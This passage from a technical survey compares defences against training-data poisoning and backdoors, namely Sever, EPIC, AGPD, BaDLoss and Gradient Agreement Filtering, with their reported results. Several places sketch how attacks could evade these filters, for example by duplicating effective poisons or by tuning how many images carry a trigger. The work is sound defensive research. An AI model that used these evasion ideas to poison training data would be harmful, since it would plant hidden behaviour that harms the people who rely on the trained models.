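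Computation is another obstacle for large networks. If a network has 86.6 million parameters, a matrix of 50,000 gradients would take about 17.5 terabytes. A program can find the top direction without storing the matrix by recomputing the gradients in several passes, but this takes time, and every round also requires retraining.

The same paper describes a variant that filters within each step of gradient descent. It robustly estimates the average gradient, updates the parameters and starts again with all the data. It needs weaker assumptions, because the set of good examples may differ from one parameter setting to the next. But it was somewhat slower in practice, because it runs the filter at every step without carrying over earlier removals.

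### Tests on drug activity and spam

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on two simple models, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large parameters) and a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier. They did not test it on a neural network. They compared Sever with six baselines. One removed nothing, and four removed the examples with the highest loss, the longest gradient, the gradient farthest from the average, or the input farthest from the average. The last, RANSAC, repeatedly fitted the model to random subsets and kept the best fit. The comparison slightly favoured RANSAC because its reported error was the lowest that any of its fits achieved.

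The drug data describe 4,084 compounds by 410 features each, and the model predicts a compound's activity. The attacker tried to make the model predict zero for every compound, using settings chosen to defeat the baselines or, in a separate test, to hurt Sever as much as possible. Each filter ran for four rounds and removed a fraction ε/2 of the data per round. With 10% poison, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, fairly close to the best baseline's 1.51. The worst baseline had an error of 2.33, and a model trained without added poison had 1.23.

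Against attacks tuned to defeat them, most baselines did worse than no filter. They mostly removed good data, which increased the poison's share of what remained. In Diakonikolas and colleagues' plots of the scores, the baselines placed the poisoned examples in the middle of the clean ones, while Sever placed them far out in the tail. With little poison, every method had lower error than the model trained on the original data, apparently because the drug data contained a few natural outliers that the filters removed.

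The spam data were 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails from the Enron corpus, with 5,116 features per email. Diakonikolas and colleagues attacked the SVM with a published poisoning method under 96 different settings. With 1% poison, Sever's error under the worst of these attacks was 7.34%, while the baselines' errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. Sever thus prevented more than half of the errors that poisoning added under the best baseline, but its error was still more than twice the 3% measured without poison.

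With 3% of the data poisoned, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Its error was at most 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but much higher in the other six. In those six, the model initially predicted the given labels of some poisoned emails. An SVM's loss is flat for such examples, so their gradients were zero and their scores low. After the filter removed other poisoned emails, the retrained model no longer predicted those emails' labels correctly, and their scores became large. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six.

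Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing the failures, and they used the true share of poison to decide how much data to remove. A defender wouldn't know how many rounds to run or how much poison to expect. Too few rounds leave hidden poison in the data, and too many remove clean examples.

### Attacks that anticipate the defence

The poisoning method in the spam test came from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, in which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang asked whether common filters survive an attacker who takes them into account. Steinhardt is also a co-author of *Sever*. They tested five filters on linear classifiers, each of which discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class:

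- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from the class centre along the line that joins the two centres
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the nearest neighbours
- the part of an example that lies outside the main directions of variation in the data

All five defences failed on two text datasets. With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever defence was used. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade the defences, did not get past them. The new attacks coordinated the poisoned examples so that each one looked normal to the filters. The damage depended on the dataset, though, and one of the attacks hardly affected a classifier distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s.

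Sever was not among the five filters, and Koh and colleagues named an attack on it as future work. Sever removes examples that lie far out along the top direction of the gradients. The similar-sounding filter based on main directions does almost the opposite. It examines the inputs instead of the gradients, assumes that clean data lie along the main directions, and removes what lies outside them.

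The failure of these filters is still relevant to Sever, because it shows how misleading a test against an unprepared attacker can be. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender trained with a different loss or made only one pass through the data, the loss-based filter again prevented much of the damage.

Sever did far better than these filters on the same emails, but its test was less demanding. Diakonikolas and colleagues varied the settings of existing attacks and reported those that hurt Sever most, but they did not optimise individual poisoned examples to keep Sever's outlier scores low. The guarantee limits the damage such an attack could do to a linear model that meets the assumptions, but only experiments could show how much it could damage a neural network.

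Two later papers tested Sever on neural networks, though only small ones trained on MNIST. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* found that Sever greatly weakened its attack, which had withstood another defence. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) introduced a stronger attack and found that Sever removed only part of the damage. The table shows the drop in accuracy from this attack, in percentage points, with and without Sever.

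| Model (clean accuracy) | Poisoned examples per 100 clean | Loss without Sever | Loss with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (92.4%) | 3 | 22.8 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression (92.4%) | 10 | 63.8 | 59.8 |
| Fully connected network (98.0%) | 3 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Fully connected network (98.0%) | 10 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Convolutional network (99.1%) | 3 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Convolutional network (99.1%) | 10 | 20.1 | 16.6 |

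Sever recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy at the lower poison rate and between 6% and 22% at the higher one. When the attack kept the poisoned inputs within the range of the clean data, it did less damage, but Sever recovered less. For logistic regression with three poisoned examples per 100, Sever reduced the accuracy loss only from 11.3 to 9.7 points.

These results are worse than the spam experiment would suggest, even for a linear model. One possible reason is that a badly damaged model misclassifies many clean examples, which makes their gradients large and varied too. σ is then large at the damaged model's parameters, so the guarantee permits a large error. The attack did not specifically target Sever, so the results do not show how much harm an attack that did could cause.

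*Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) extended the search for unusual gradients to larger networks, but its aim was to find training examples that make a model worse, such as mislabelled images. Influence functions, the established tools for this, estimate how a model would change without a given example. They require inverting the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which takes too much computation for a large network. The paper instead treats the problem as outlier detection among gradients, and reports better results than many influence-based methods on image and text data. These results do not show that the method protects against poison that an attacker has optimised to look normal.

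### Robust statistics since Sever

Sever applies a method for robust mean estimation to gradients. Such methods estimate an average when someone has corrupted part of the sample. Better estimators could therefore lead to better gradient filters, and researchers have improved the estimators in several ways.

One improvement is to down-weight suspected examples gradually instead of deleting them, so that a wrongly suspected example loses only some of its influence at first. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyse methods that give every data point a weight and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the weighted data vary less in their top direction. Each weight has a fixed maximum, which prevents the method from concentrating on a few points. Each step computes only one top direction, as in Sever, and lowers the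 weights of points with high scores. In the ten-example case, an update that halved the outliers' weight would, before rescaling, reduce the weight of the clean examples at (−1, 0) by about 10%, those at (0, 1) and (0, −1) by 3%, and those at (1, 0) by almost nothing.

These methods do not require the spread of the clean data, σ, whereas the version of Sever with a guarantee does. The user must still estimate how many outliers there are and set the trimming level slightly above that number. The analysis holds while the trimmed share is below one third, and Oliveira and colleagues saw the same limit in their numerical experiments. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had already shown that at one third or more, such a method can settle on weights arbitrarily far from the best ones.

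The √ε in Sever's guarantee has proved hard to improve. The reweighting methods can do better if the clean data have the same variance in every direction, or if the user knows how the variance differs between directions. For such data with bounded fourth moments, which rules out very heavy tails, the error due to corruption falls from the order of ε^(1/2) to ε^(3/4). At 1% corruption, ignoring constants, this is a fall from 0.1 to 0.03 in units of the data's spread. Gradients rarely meet either condition. For the general case, Oliveira and colleagues cite theoretical evidence that no efficient algorithm may be able to beat √ε, at least without a sample that grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

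Algorithms that do better in the general case require stronger assumptions and far more data. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) covers log-concave data, a broad family of distributions with a single peak and light tails that includes the normal distribution. Its error is of the order of m · ε^(1−1/m), where the user chooses m and a larger m brings the exponent closer to 1. The sample size must be at least (md/ε)^(C₀m) for some constant C₀. Even with C₀ = 1, m = 4, only d = 100 dimensions and ε = 1% corruption, that is more than 10¹⁸ examples.

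Outliers are easier to handle when the attacker is more restricted. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies outliers made by shifting ordinary data points by arbitrary amounts. These points keep the random scatter of the clean data, so the error can in some cases shrink to zero as the sample grows. This is impossible in general when the attacker can choose points freely. A faulty sensor might produce such shifts, but a poisoner has no reason to limit an attack to them.

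*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) moves the filter back into the training loop and uses losses instead of gradients. At each step, its method computes the losses of k sampled examples, accepts those in the lower part of the distribution, and updates the model on just one of them. This avoids a matrix of gradients and has proven guarantees under certain conditions on the sample size and the amount of corruption. Versions that average over a batch or use momentum, as most neural-network training does, still lack a convergence theory. A low loss is also weak evidence that an example is clean, because Koh and colleagues built poisoned data that the damaged model fits well.

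## Dropping examples that are isolated within their class

Sever detects poison through a direction that many poisoned gradients share. Yang and colleagues instead observed that, in a targeted attack, the poisoned images that make the attack succeed often have gradients unlike any others in their class. Their method, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), deletes these isolated examples during training.

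### Effective and ineffective poisons

Gradient Matching alters 500 images so that their gradients match the target's, but the attack may succeed with fewer. Yang and colleagues tested different subsets to look for the smallest one that was enough for the attack to succeed. They call the images in this subset effective poisons, and the attack fails without them.

Only about 8% of the poisons were effective when the network trained from scratch. In transfer learning, where the defender keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a new last layer, the share was about 90%. The paper's explanation is that the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, and within that limit few images can match the target's gradient across all of a network's parameters. A single layer has far fewer parameters, so most images can match the gradient.

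The effective poisons all imitate the target's gradient, and their measured similarity to it rose during training. After a few epochs, however, they were very different from one another. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having made them from different images.

Both can be true. Suppose 40 gradients of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the target's gradient and otherwise point in unrelated directions. Any two of them then have a similarity of only 0.09, but their average has a similarity of 0.89 to the target, because the unrelated parts mostly cancel. The ineffective poisons move only part of the way towards the target's gradient and, according to the paper, become more alike and form larger clusters.

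### How EPIC works

EPIC uses medoids, which are examples chosen to represent the others in their class. It runs as follows:

1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period of K epochs.
2. Compute the last-layer gradient of every example.
3. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids so that the examples lie as close as possible to their nearest medoid.
4. Assign every example to the nearest medoid in its class.
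5. Delete each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
6. Train on the remaining data for T epochs and return to step 2.

Finding the best set of medoids is NP-hard, so EPIC adds them one at a time, always choosing the example that most reduces the total distance. The benefit of adding a given example never grows as the set gets larger, a property called submodularity. This property guarantees that this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

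Suppose six images are labelled "dog" in a dataset that also contains cats and ships, and one of them, image F, is poisoned. The attacker wants the model to call a particular photograph of a ship a dog, so they made F to produce a gradient like that of a ship labelled "dog".

| Image | Predicted dog | Predicted cat | Predicted ship | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
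| C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The gradient at the last layer's outputs is the list of predicted probabilities minus the label, so A has the gradient (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05). With three medoids, the greedy method first chooses C, which has the smallest total distance to the other images. It then chooses D, which lies close to E (E would do equally well), and finally F, which is far from both C and D. A and B join C's group, and E joins D's. F is alone in its group, so EPIC deletes it.

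The model gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.50 for both E and F, so a filter based on loss cannot separate them. EPIC also uses how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. But a clean photograph of a dog on a boat might produce the same probabilities as F, and EPIC would then delete it too.

The number of medoids also affects which examples EPIC drops. A fourth medoid would be A (or B), and B would then move from C's cluster to A's. C would be alone in its cluster, so EPIC would drop it even though it is clean and quite typical.

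Yang and colleagues compared EPIC on CIFAR-10 with two simpler rules, one that drops the examples with the highest loss and one that drops those with the lowest confidence. Both rules removed more clean data than EPIC did and failed to eliminate the effective poisons. At different times in training, the effective poisons lay among the clean images of their own class, among those of the target's class, or on the border between the two, so no single cut-off for loss or confidence would have caught them all.

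### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives average attack success rates and test accuracies in per cent. Training from scratch lasted 200 epochs. In Bullseye Polytope, the attacker alters images until the network's internal representation of the target lies near the centre of the altered images' representations. Feature Collision is the attack by Shafahi and colleagues that Hong and colleagues used to test clipping. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the training images.

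| Attack | Training | Poisoned datasets | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | from scratch | 100 | 45 | 1 | 94.95 | 90.26 |
| Sleeper Agent | from scratch | 20 | 78.54 | 11.55 | 94.42 | 88.28 |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 100 | 86 | 1 | 94.69 | 94.80 |
| Feature Collision | last layer only | 20 | 40 | 0 | 94.68 | 94.81 |
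| Bullseye Polytope | fine-tuning all layers | 20 | 80 | 0 | 92.24 | 92.38 |

The protection is strong, but when the network trains from scratch, accuracy on clean images falls from 94.95% to 90.26%, which almost doubles the number of errors. Transfer learning and fine-tuning showed no loss, perhaps because the pretrained network already had good features and did not need the deleted images. Each zero in the table comes from only 20 datasets, so the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

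A second set of 200-epoch runs compared EPIC with other defences against Gradient Matching. EPIC-0.1 uses 10% of the data as medoids and EPIC-0.3 uses 30%, so a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images starts with 500 or 1,500 medoids.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) | Time (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 94.95 | 1:18 |
| Spectral Signatures | 10 | 92.99 | 3:22 |
| Activation Clustering | 11 | 90.88 | 2:33 |
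| DP-SGD | 2 | 80.71 | 1:23 |
| EPIC-0.1 | 2.3 | 92.50 | 1:50 |
| EPIC-0.2 | 1.0 | 89.71 | 1:35 |
| EPIC-0.3 | 0.7 | 87.05 | 1:28 |

Spectral Signatures resembles Sever but works on activations. For each class, it finds the direction along which the last-layer activations vary most and removes the examples that lie farthest out along it. Activation Clustering divides each class's last-layer activations into two groups and removes the smaller one if the groups are distinct enough.

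DP-SGD stopped the attack about as well as EPIC-0.1 but lost almost 12 more percentage points of accuracy. It took five minutes longer than ordinary training. This is surprisingly little for a method that clips every example's gradient, so the implementation may have clipped whole batches instead.

Going from EPIC-0.1 to EPIC-0.3 protects one or two more targets in a hundred but lowers accuracy by 5.5 points. The attack success rate varied by about 0.6 points between runs for either setting, so the gain is probably real but small. EPIC-0.3 uses more medoids, which makes the clusters smaller, so it deletes more clean images. Deleting more images also makes it finish sooner, despite its longer warm-up (30 epochs instead of 10).

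The larger settings look more useful against a stronger attacker. When the attacker could change each pixel by twice as much, Gradient Matching succeeded in 90% of 20 cases after 40 epochs of undefended training. EPIC-0.1 reduced the success rate to 10%, with 91.15% accuracy, and EPIC-0.2 reduced it to zero, with 89.07% accuracy.

The closest competitor was adversarial poisoning, in which the defender creates poisoned images during training so that the model learns to resist them. In 40-epoch runs, its middle setting reduced the success rate of the Gradient Matching attack from 25% to 1% with 90.67% accuracy, while EPIC-0.1 reduced it to 2.7% with 90.92% accuracy. Adversarial poisoning took about two hours, compared with 22 minutes for EPIC-0.1.

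On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, both methods blocked Bullseye Polytope on all ten datasets. Accuracy was 61.80% without a defense, 57.50% with EPIC-0.2, and 53.54% with adversarial poisoning. Training took one hour with EPIC-0.2 and seven hours with adversarial poisoning.

### The theorem and attackers who know the defence

Yang and colleagues prove that training with EPIC proceeds similarly to training on all the data. The theorem assumes that the squared length of the gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the loss, so training cannot stall while the loss is still high. Let ρ be the most that dropping examples changes the length of the full gradient. Under gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the bound on the training loss shrinks by the same factor per step as with all the data, but it levels off above zero, at a value roughly proportional to ρ when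 ρ is small.

The result is therefore useful only if ρ is small, which the theorem does not prove. The evidence that it is small comes from CIFAR-10, where the gradient of the examples EPIC kept was much closer to the full gradient than that of random subsets of the same size. The theorem also concerns only the overall training loss, so it does not guarantee that EPIC removes the poison. It also allows large errors on a few rare images, because these hardly change the average loss.

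Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they do not test an attack designed to evade EPIC. Most of their experiments use poisoned datasets that the attacks' inventors published. To get past EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons that form clusters. Yang and colleagues argue that forcing the poisons' gradients to stay similar throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They also argue that starting from similar images would not produce clusters, because the loss is not convex. They leave a systematic search for better starting images to future work.

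An attacker who can add images as well as alter existing ones may be able to evade the filter more easily by copying each effective poison. The copy has the same gradient as the original, so both would fall in the same cluster and neither would be isolated. Forty effective poisons with one copy each would take up only 80 of the 500 places. A search for duplicates would find exact copies, but perhaps not slightly altered ones.

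### A second direction within a class

Backdoors with a visible trigger may cause the same difficulty without any effort by the attacker, because the shared trigger can make the poisoned images in a class form a separate cluster. Yuan, Wei and colleagues look for such a cluster with their method, AGPD, in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023; conference version at ICLR 2025).

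AGPD uses gradients with respect to activations rather than parameters. For each image, it computes the derivative of the model's score for the image's label with respect to the activations in one layer, then averages over all positions in the image to get one number per channel. The resulting vector describes which changes in the activations would raise the score. A backdoored network produces similar final activations for clean and poisoned images of the target class, but the inputs are very different, so Yuan and colleagues expected these vectors to point in different directions.

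The method needs a few images that the defender knows to be clean, and it has four steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data. In each class, compare the activation gradient of every image with that of a clean reference image, using cosine similarity.
2. Find the image whose gradient is farthest from the reference. For every image in the class, take the similarity to the reference minus the similarity to this farthest image. The root mean square of these differences measures the spread of the class.
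3. Flag the classes whose spread is far above the median of all classes, using the layer where the gap is clearest.
4. In a flagged class, remove the images that are much closer to the farthest image than to the reference. Find the new farthest image and repeat until the class is empty. Then go back to the round where the scores were most stable, and restore everything removed after it.

Suppose the clean images in a class have a similarity of 0.9 to the reference and 0.1 to the farthest image, which is poisoned. Each clean image contributes a difference of 0.8, so the spread is about 0.8 whether 1% or 10% of the class is poisoned. This may explain why AGPD still found around 90% of the poison under most attacks when only 0.5% of the data was poisoned, while two of the older detectors found almost none at that level. But by the same arithmetic, a single clean image with a very unusual gradient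 could raise the spread of its class just as much.

Most of the main tests poisoned 10% of the data, or 5% when the attack left the labels correct. The table gives averages for a ResNet over several attacks.

| Dataset | Attacks | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 96.66 | 0.17 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.92 | 0.14 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5 | 93.78 | 0.20 |
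| DTD (textures) | 5 | 99.61 | 1.43 |
| 200 classes of ImageNet | 3 | 98.20 | 0.35 |

These false positive rates are very low. On CIFAR-10, 0.17% is fewer than 80 of the 45,000 clean images. With another architecture, VGG19, the rate rose to 6.9% under BadNets, the classic attack that uses a small patch as its trigger. That would be about 3,100 clean images.

In a test with five triggers, each leading to a different target class, AGPD still found 92% of the poisoned images. When an attack targets every class, no class stands out, so the method uses a fixed limit for the spread instead. The main tests used ten clean images per class, but one per class was enough to find more than 90% of the poisoned images under many attacks.

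Yuan and colleagues judged the detectors by recall, false positive rate and F1, which do not measure whether a model retrained on the filtered data would still respond to the trigger. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, AGPD found 90% of 5,000 poisoned images and missed about 500. In the tests of BaDLoss described below, a similar patch on 500 images produced a 93% attack success rate. The triggers and networks differed, so the comparison only suggests that a detector with high recall can still leave a working backdoor.

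The comparison with older detectors also needs care. Spectral Signatures had an average recall of only 11% on CIFAR-10. In most of the tests with 5,000 poisoned images, its recall and false positive rate imply that it removed only 1,400 to 1,500 images, so it could have found at most about 30% of the poison even with a perfect ranking. SCAn, which looks for two groups in the activations of a class, was a stronger baseline. It did better than AGPD against BadNets but found nothing when the attack targeted all classes.

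The tests included Adap-Blend, an attack designed to defeat detectors that look for separate groups of activations. AGPD found 89% of its poisoned images. To evade AGPD, an attacker would have to hide the directions of the activation gradients instead, which Adap-Blend is not designed to do.

### Unusual loss trajectories and simultaneous attacks

A filter that relied on losses would take much less computation and memory than one that compares gradients, because a loss is a single number that training computes anyway. But it is hard to know which losses are suspicious. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples whose loss is very low early in training, because it assumes that a model learns a trigger quickly. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Yuan and colleagues, it found 90% of the poison under BadNets but less than 1% under Adap-Blend and under Input-Aware, an attack whose trigger changes from image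 to image. Models take longer to learn such triggers.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found that models learn some backdoors faster than clean data and others more slowly. Poisoned images from the Narcissus attack had a higher loss than clean images until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. Their method, BaDLoss, therefore compares entire loss trajectories.

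In BaDLoss, the defender adds 250 images known to be clean to the training data, trains for 30% of the usual number of epochs, and records every example's loss after each epoch. An example's losses form a vector called its trajectory. The method measures the distance from each trajectory to the 50 nearest trajectories of known clean images and averages the logarithms of these distances. It then removes the 40% of examples with the highest averages and trains a new model on the rest. Storing the losses for ImageNet's 1.2 million images over 15 epochs takes only 72 megabytes.

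The paper focuses mainly on the case where several attackers poison the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, Alex and colleagues combined seven backdoors, which together affected about 8% of the images. The undefended model learned all seven, with an average success rate of 81%, and lost little accuracy on clean images. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger worked on 1% of images when it was the only attack and on 93% when the other attacks were present.

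Existing defences did poorly in this setting, often because they rely on one attacked class standing out. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 63% with eight of these defences, compared with 8% with BaDLoss. The next table shows how the result depends on the share of examples that BaDLoss removes.

| Share removed | CIFAR-10 attack success (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | GTSRB attack success (%) | GTSRB accuracy (%) |
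|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.1 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 97.1 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 91.3 | 48.2 | 96.8 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 91.0 | 35.9 | 97.6 |
| 30% | 33.3 | 89.9 | 24.5 | 96.1 |
| 40% | 11.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 94.8 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 85.8 | 5.0 | 91.5 |

(The CIFAR-10 figure at 40% differs from the 8% in the main results, almost entirely because of a higher success rate for one attack, which blends random noise into the images.)

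On CIFAR-10, removing 10% of the data did not change the average, although only 8% was poisoned. The images with the most unusual trajectories must therefore have been largely clean. BaDLoss had to discard 20,000 images to remove enough poison. At most about 4,000 of them were poisoned, so it also discarded at least 35% of the clean data. AGPD's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.17%, though it was tested against different attacks, each of which poisoned a larger share of the data.

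Removing 40% of the data also makes BaDLoss look better in the comparison. Spectral Signatures removed only 15% and left an attack success rate of 46% on CIFAR-10, which is lower than BaDLoss's rate after removing 20%. On GTSRB, however, Spectral Signatures left the rate at 81% after removing 15%, and BaDLoss did much better after removing 10%. Alex and colleagues chose the 40% share by looking at accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10. A real defender could not measure attack success without knowing the triggers, but the same setting also worked on other datasets without further tuning.

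One of these was ImageNet, where only 0.28% of the images were poisoned. BaDLoss reduced the average success rate of five simultaneous attacks from 89% to 16%, and accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.5%. Because so few images were poisoned, fewer than 1% of the removed images can have been poisoned. Two of the attacks still succeeded 46% and 30% of the time.

BaDLoss had mixed results when only one attack was used at a time. On CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate from 79% to 4%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. On GTSRB, the average success rate was 33% with BaDLoss and 10% with Neural Cleanse, which searches each class for a small trigger. Neural Cleanse made no difference on GTSRB when the attacks were used simultaneously.

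In the GTSRB test with simultaneous attacks, BaDLoss rejected 52.5% of the clean images in the smallest tenth of the classes but 25.5% in the largest tenth. It rejected 95.1% of the poisoned images. Alex and colleagues suggest including a minimum number of known clean images from each class, but did not test whether this helps.

The paper also does not test an attack designed to evade BaDLoss. An attacker could choose the strength of the trigger or the number of poisoned images so that their losses follow those of clean images. The paper argues that optimising a trigger this way would take too many training runs to be practical. It leaves simpler evasion methods to future work, and adjusting the number of poisoned images might be one of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the model learned the random-noise backdoor more slowly than clean data when few images carried it and more quickly when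 many did, so some number in between might produce a loss trajectory close to normal.

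## Comparing micro-batches and workers within one step

EPIC and BaDLoss score every training example separately. Comparing the gradients of whole batches or micro-batches takes much less computation, because ordinary training code already computes these averaged gradients. But averaging hides a single poisoned example among the clean ones.

### How batch size affects detection

Suppose each clean gradient is a small common part plus random noise of norm s, and one poisoned gradient has norm r. In the average over a batch of n, the poisoned gradient contributes a vector of norm r/n, while the noise partly cancels to a norm of about s/√n. The ratio of the two is r/(s√n), so the poisoned gradient stands out from the noise half as much in a batch four times as large.

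The table uses s = 10 and r = 30. The fifth column gives the increase in the length of the batch gradient, assuming the poison is at right angles to the noise and the common part is negligible.

| Batch size | Poison | Noise | Ratio | Increase in length | Clean examples lost if the batch is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.75 | 3.54 | 1.06 | 46% | 7 |
| 32 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 13% | 31 |
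| 128 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 3% | 127 |

An increase of 46% might stand out, but one of 3% would disappear in the normal variation between batches. Rejecting the larger batch also costs more. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the batches are random, 8% of batches of 8 contain at least one poisoned example, compared with 72% of batches of 128. A perfect detector that rejected every affected batch would discard about 7% of the clean data in the first case and 72% in the second. (Engineers do skip whole batches because of their norm in language-model training, but mainly to keep it stable.)

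When many poisoned gradients point the same way, a 1% poisoning rate shifts the average by 0.3 at any batch size, while the noise shrinks as the batch grows. But large batches all contain roughly the same shift, so comparing them with each other does not reveal it.

### Gradient Agreement Filtering

Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, proposed a filter that compares the directions of micro-batch gradients. Gradient Agreement Filtering (GAF) uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a larger value means less agreement. Each training step runs as follows:

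1. Split the batch into k micro-batches and compute the gradient of each.
2. Pick one micro-batch at random and start a running sum with its gradient.
3. Compute the cosine distance between the next micro-batch's gradient and the running sum.
4. If the distance is at most a threshold τ, add the gradient to the sum. Otherwise, leave it out.
5. After going through all the micro-batches, divide the sum by the number of gradients in it and update the model. If the sum still contains only the first gradient, skip the update.

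GAF's result depends on the order of the micro-batches. For example, suppose three micro-batches have the gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−3, 4), and τ = 0.97. If the sum starts with (1, 0), GAF adds the second gradient, which has a distance of 0.2, but leaves out the third, which has a distance of 1.32 to the new sum. If the sum starts with (−3, 4), the other two gradients have distances of 1.6 and 1, so GAF skips the step. Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest trying every micro-batch as the starting point, but leave this to future work.

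The idea came from an experiment that trained a network on images of random noise. The network reached 100% training accuracy by memorising the images, but after the early iterations the cosine distance between its micro-batch gradients was always above 0.99. On real images, the distance also approached 1 late in training. Chaubard and colleagues concluded that when micro-batch gradients point in very different directions, the step mostly makes the model memorise individual examples.

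A threshold of 0.97 requires a cosine similarity of only 0.03. The smaller network has 11 million parameters, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.0003. Real gradients are less random than that, but a similarity of 0.03 still suggests that two micro-batches have something in common.

Batch size also affects the similarity between micro-batches. If the common part of the gradients has length c and each micro-batch contains u examples, two micro-batches have an expected similarity of roughly c²/(c² + s²/u). With c = 0.2 and s = 10, this is 0.04 for 100 examples and 0.17 for 500. A cosine distance threshold of 0.97 rejects pairs with a similarity below 0.03, so it rejects many pairs of small micro-batches but hardly any pairs of large ones. As the model learns and c falls to 0.1, the similarity of the small ones drops to 0.01 and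 GAF skips most steps, which is rather like stopping training before the model memorises the data.

### Results with wrong labels

Chaubard and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 after randomly replacing a share of the labels. Each of two processors handled a micro-batch of 100 images, one from each class. Because there were only two micro-batches, any disagreement between them caused the whole step to be skipped. They tried thresholds from 0.95 to 1.05 and found that 1 worked best with clean labels and 0.97 with wrong ones. The last row of the table is for CIFAR-100N-Fine, which has the same images with labels from a human annotator who got 40.2% of them wrong.

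| Wrong labels | Accuracy with averaging (%) | Accuracy with GAF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 63 |
| 15% | 53 | 60 |
| 30% | 40 | 54 |
| 50% | 33 | 48 |
| 60% | 20 | 39 |
| 75% | 11 | 13 |
| 40.2%, human errors | 52.1 | 61.4 |

The gain is small with clean labels (0.2 points before rounding) and largest with 60% wrong labels, where different parts of the paper give it as 18.2, 18.4 and 19 points. These are validation accuracies, and the search for the best threshold may have favoured GAF slightly.

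On the human labels, ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy after 150,000 steps. With GAF, training accuracy was only 59.6% after 600,000 steps, and validation accuracy was still rising slowly. This fits the idea that GAF prevents memorisation. It also weakens the paper's claim that GAF needs almost ten times less computation, because the GAF run was several times longer, even though each step used a smaller batch.

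The benefit shrank as the micro-batches grew from 100 to 500 images, even though the best threshold fell to 0.95.

Random label errors push the model in many unrelated directions, so two micro-batches rarely agree on them. But if an attacker puts a backdoor trigger in 1% of the images, 63% of micro-batches of 100 include at least one such image, and in 40% of steps both micro-batches do. Their gradients might then agree partly because of the trigger, and GAF could even favour the poisoned steps. Gradient Matching also leaves each micro-batch looking fairly normal.

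No independent replication of the GAF results seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. A third-party implementation, *GAF microbatch pytorch*, lists replicating the CIFAR results as a to-do item. In related work, *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal* compares each example's gradient with that of its batch and excludes harmful examples from the current update only. It reports that permanent removal is not always best for the model.

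Cosine comparisons are also practical for large models, whose gradients are split across many processors. *GAC* (2026) compares the gradients of consecutive steps when training language models by reinforcement learning. Each processor computes three dot products for its own piece, and the totals across processors are enough to calculate the cosine similarity without assembling a full gradient. GAF is harder to use in such a system because it must accept or reject each micro-batch before examining the next. Chaubard and colleagues suggested filtering the gradients piece by piece but had not yet shown that this preserves the gain.

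### Rules for faulty and hostile workers

Researchers have studied a similar problem in distributed training, where many computers, called workers, each send a gradient to a central server. Some workers may be Byzantine, meaning that they are faulty or hostile and send arbitrary vectors.

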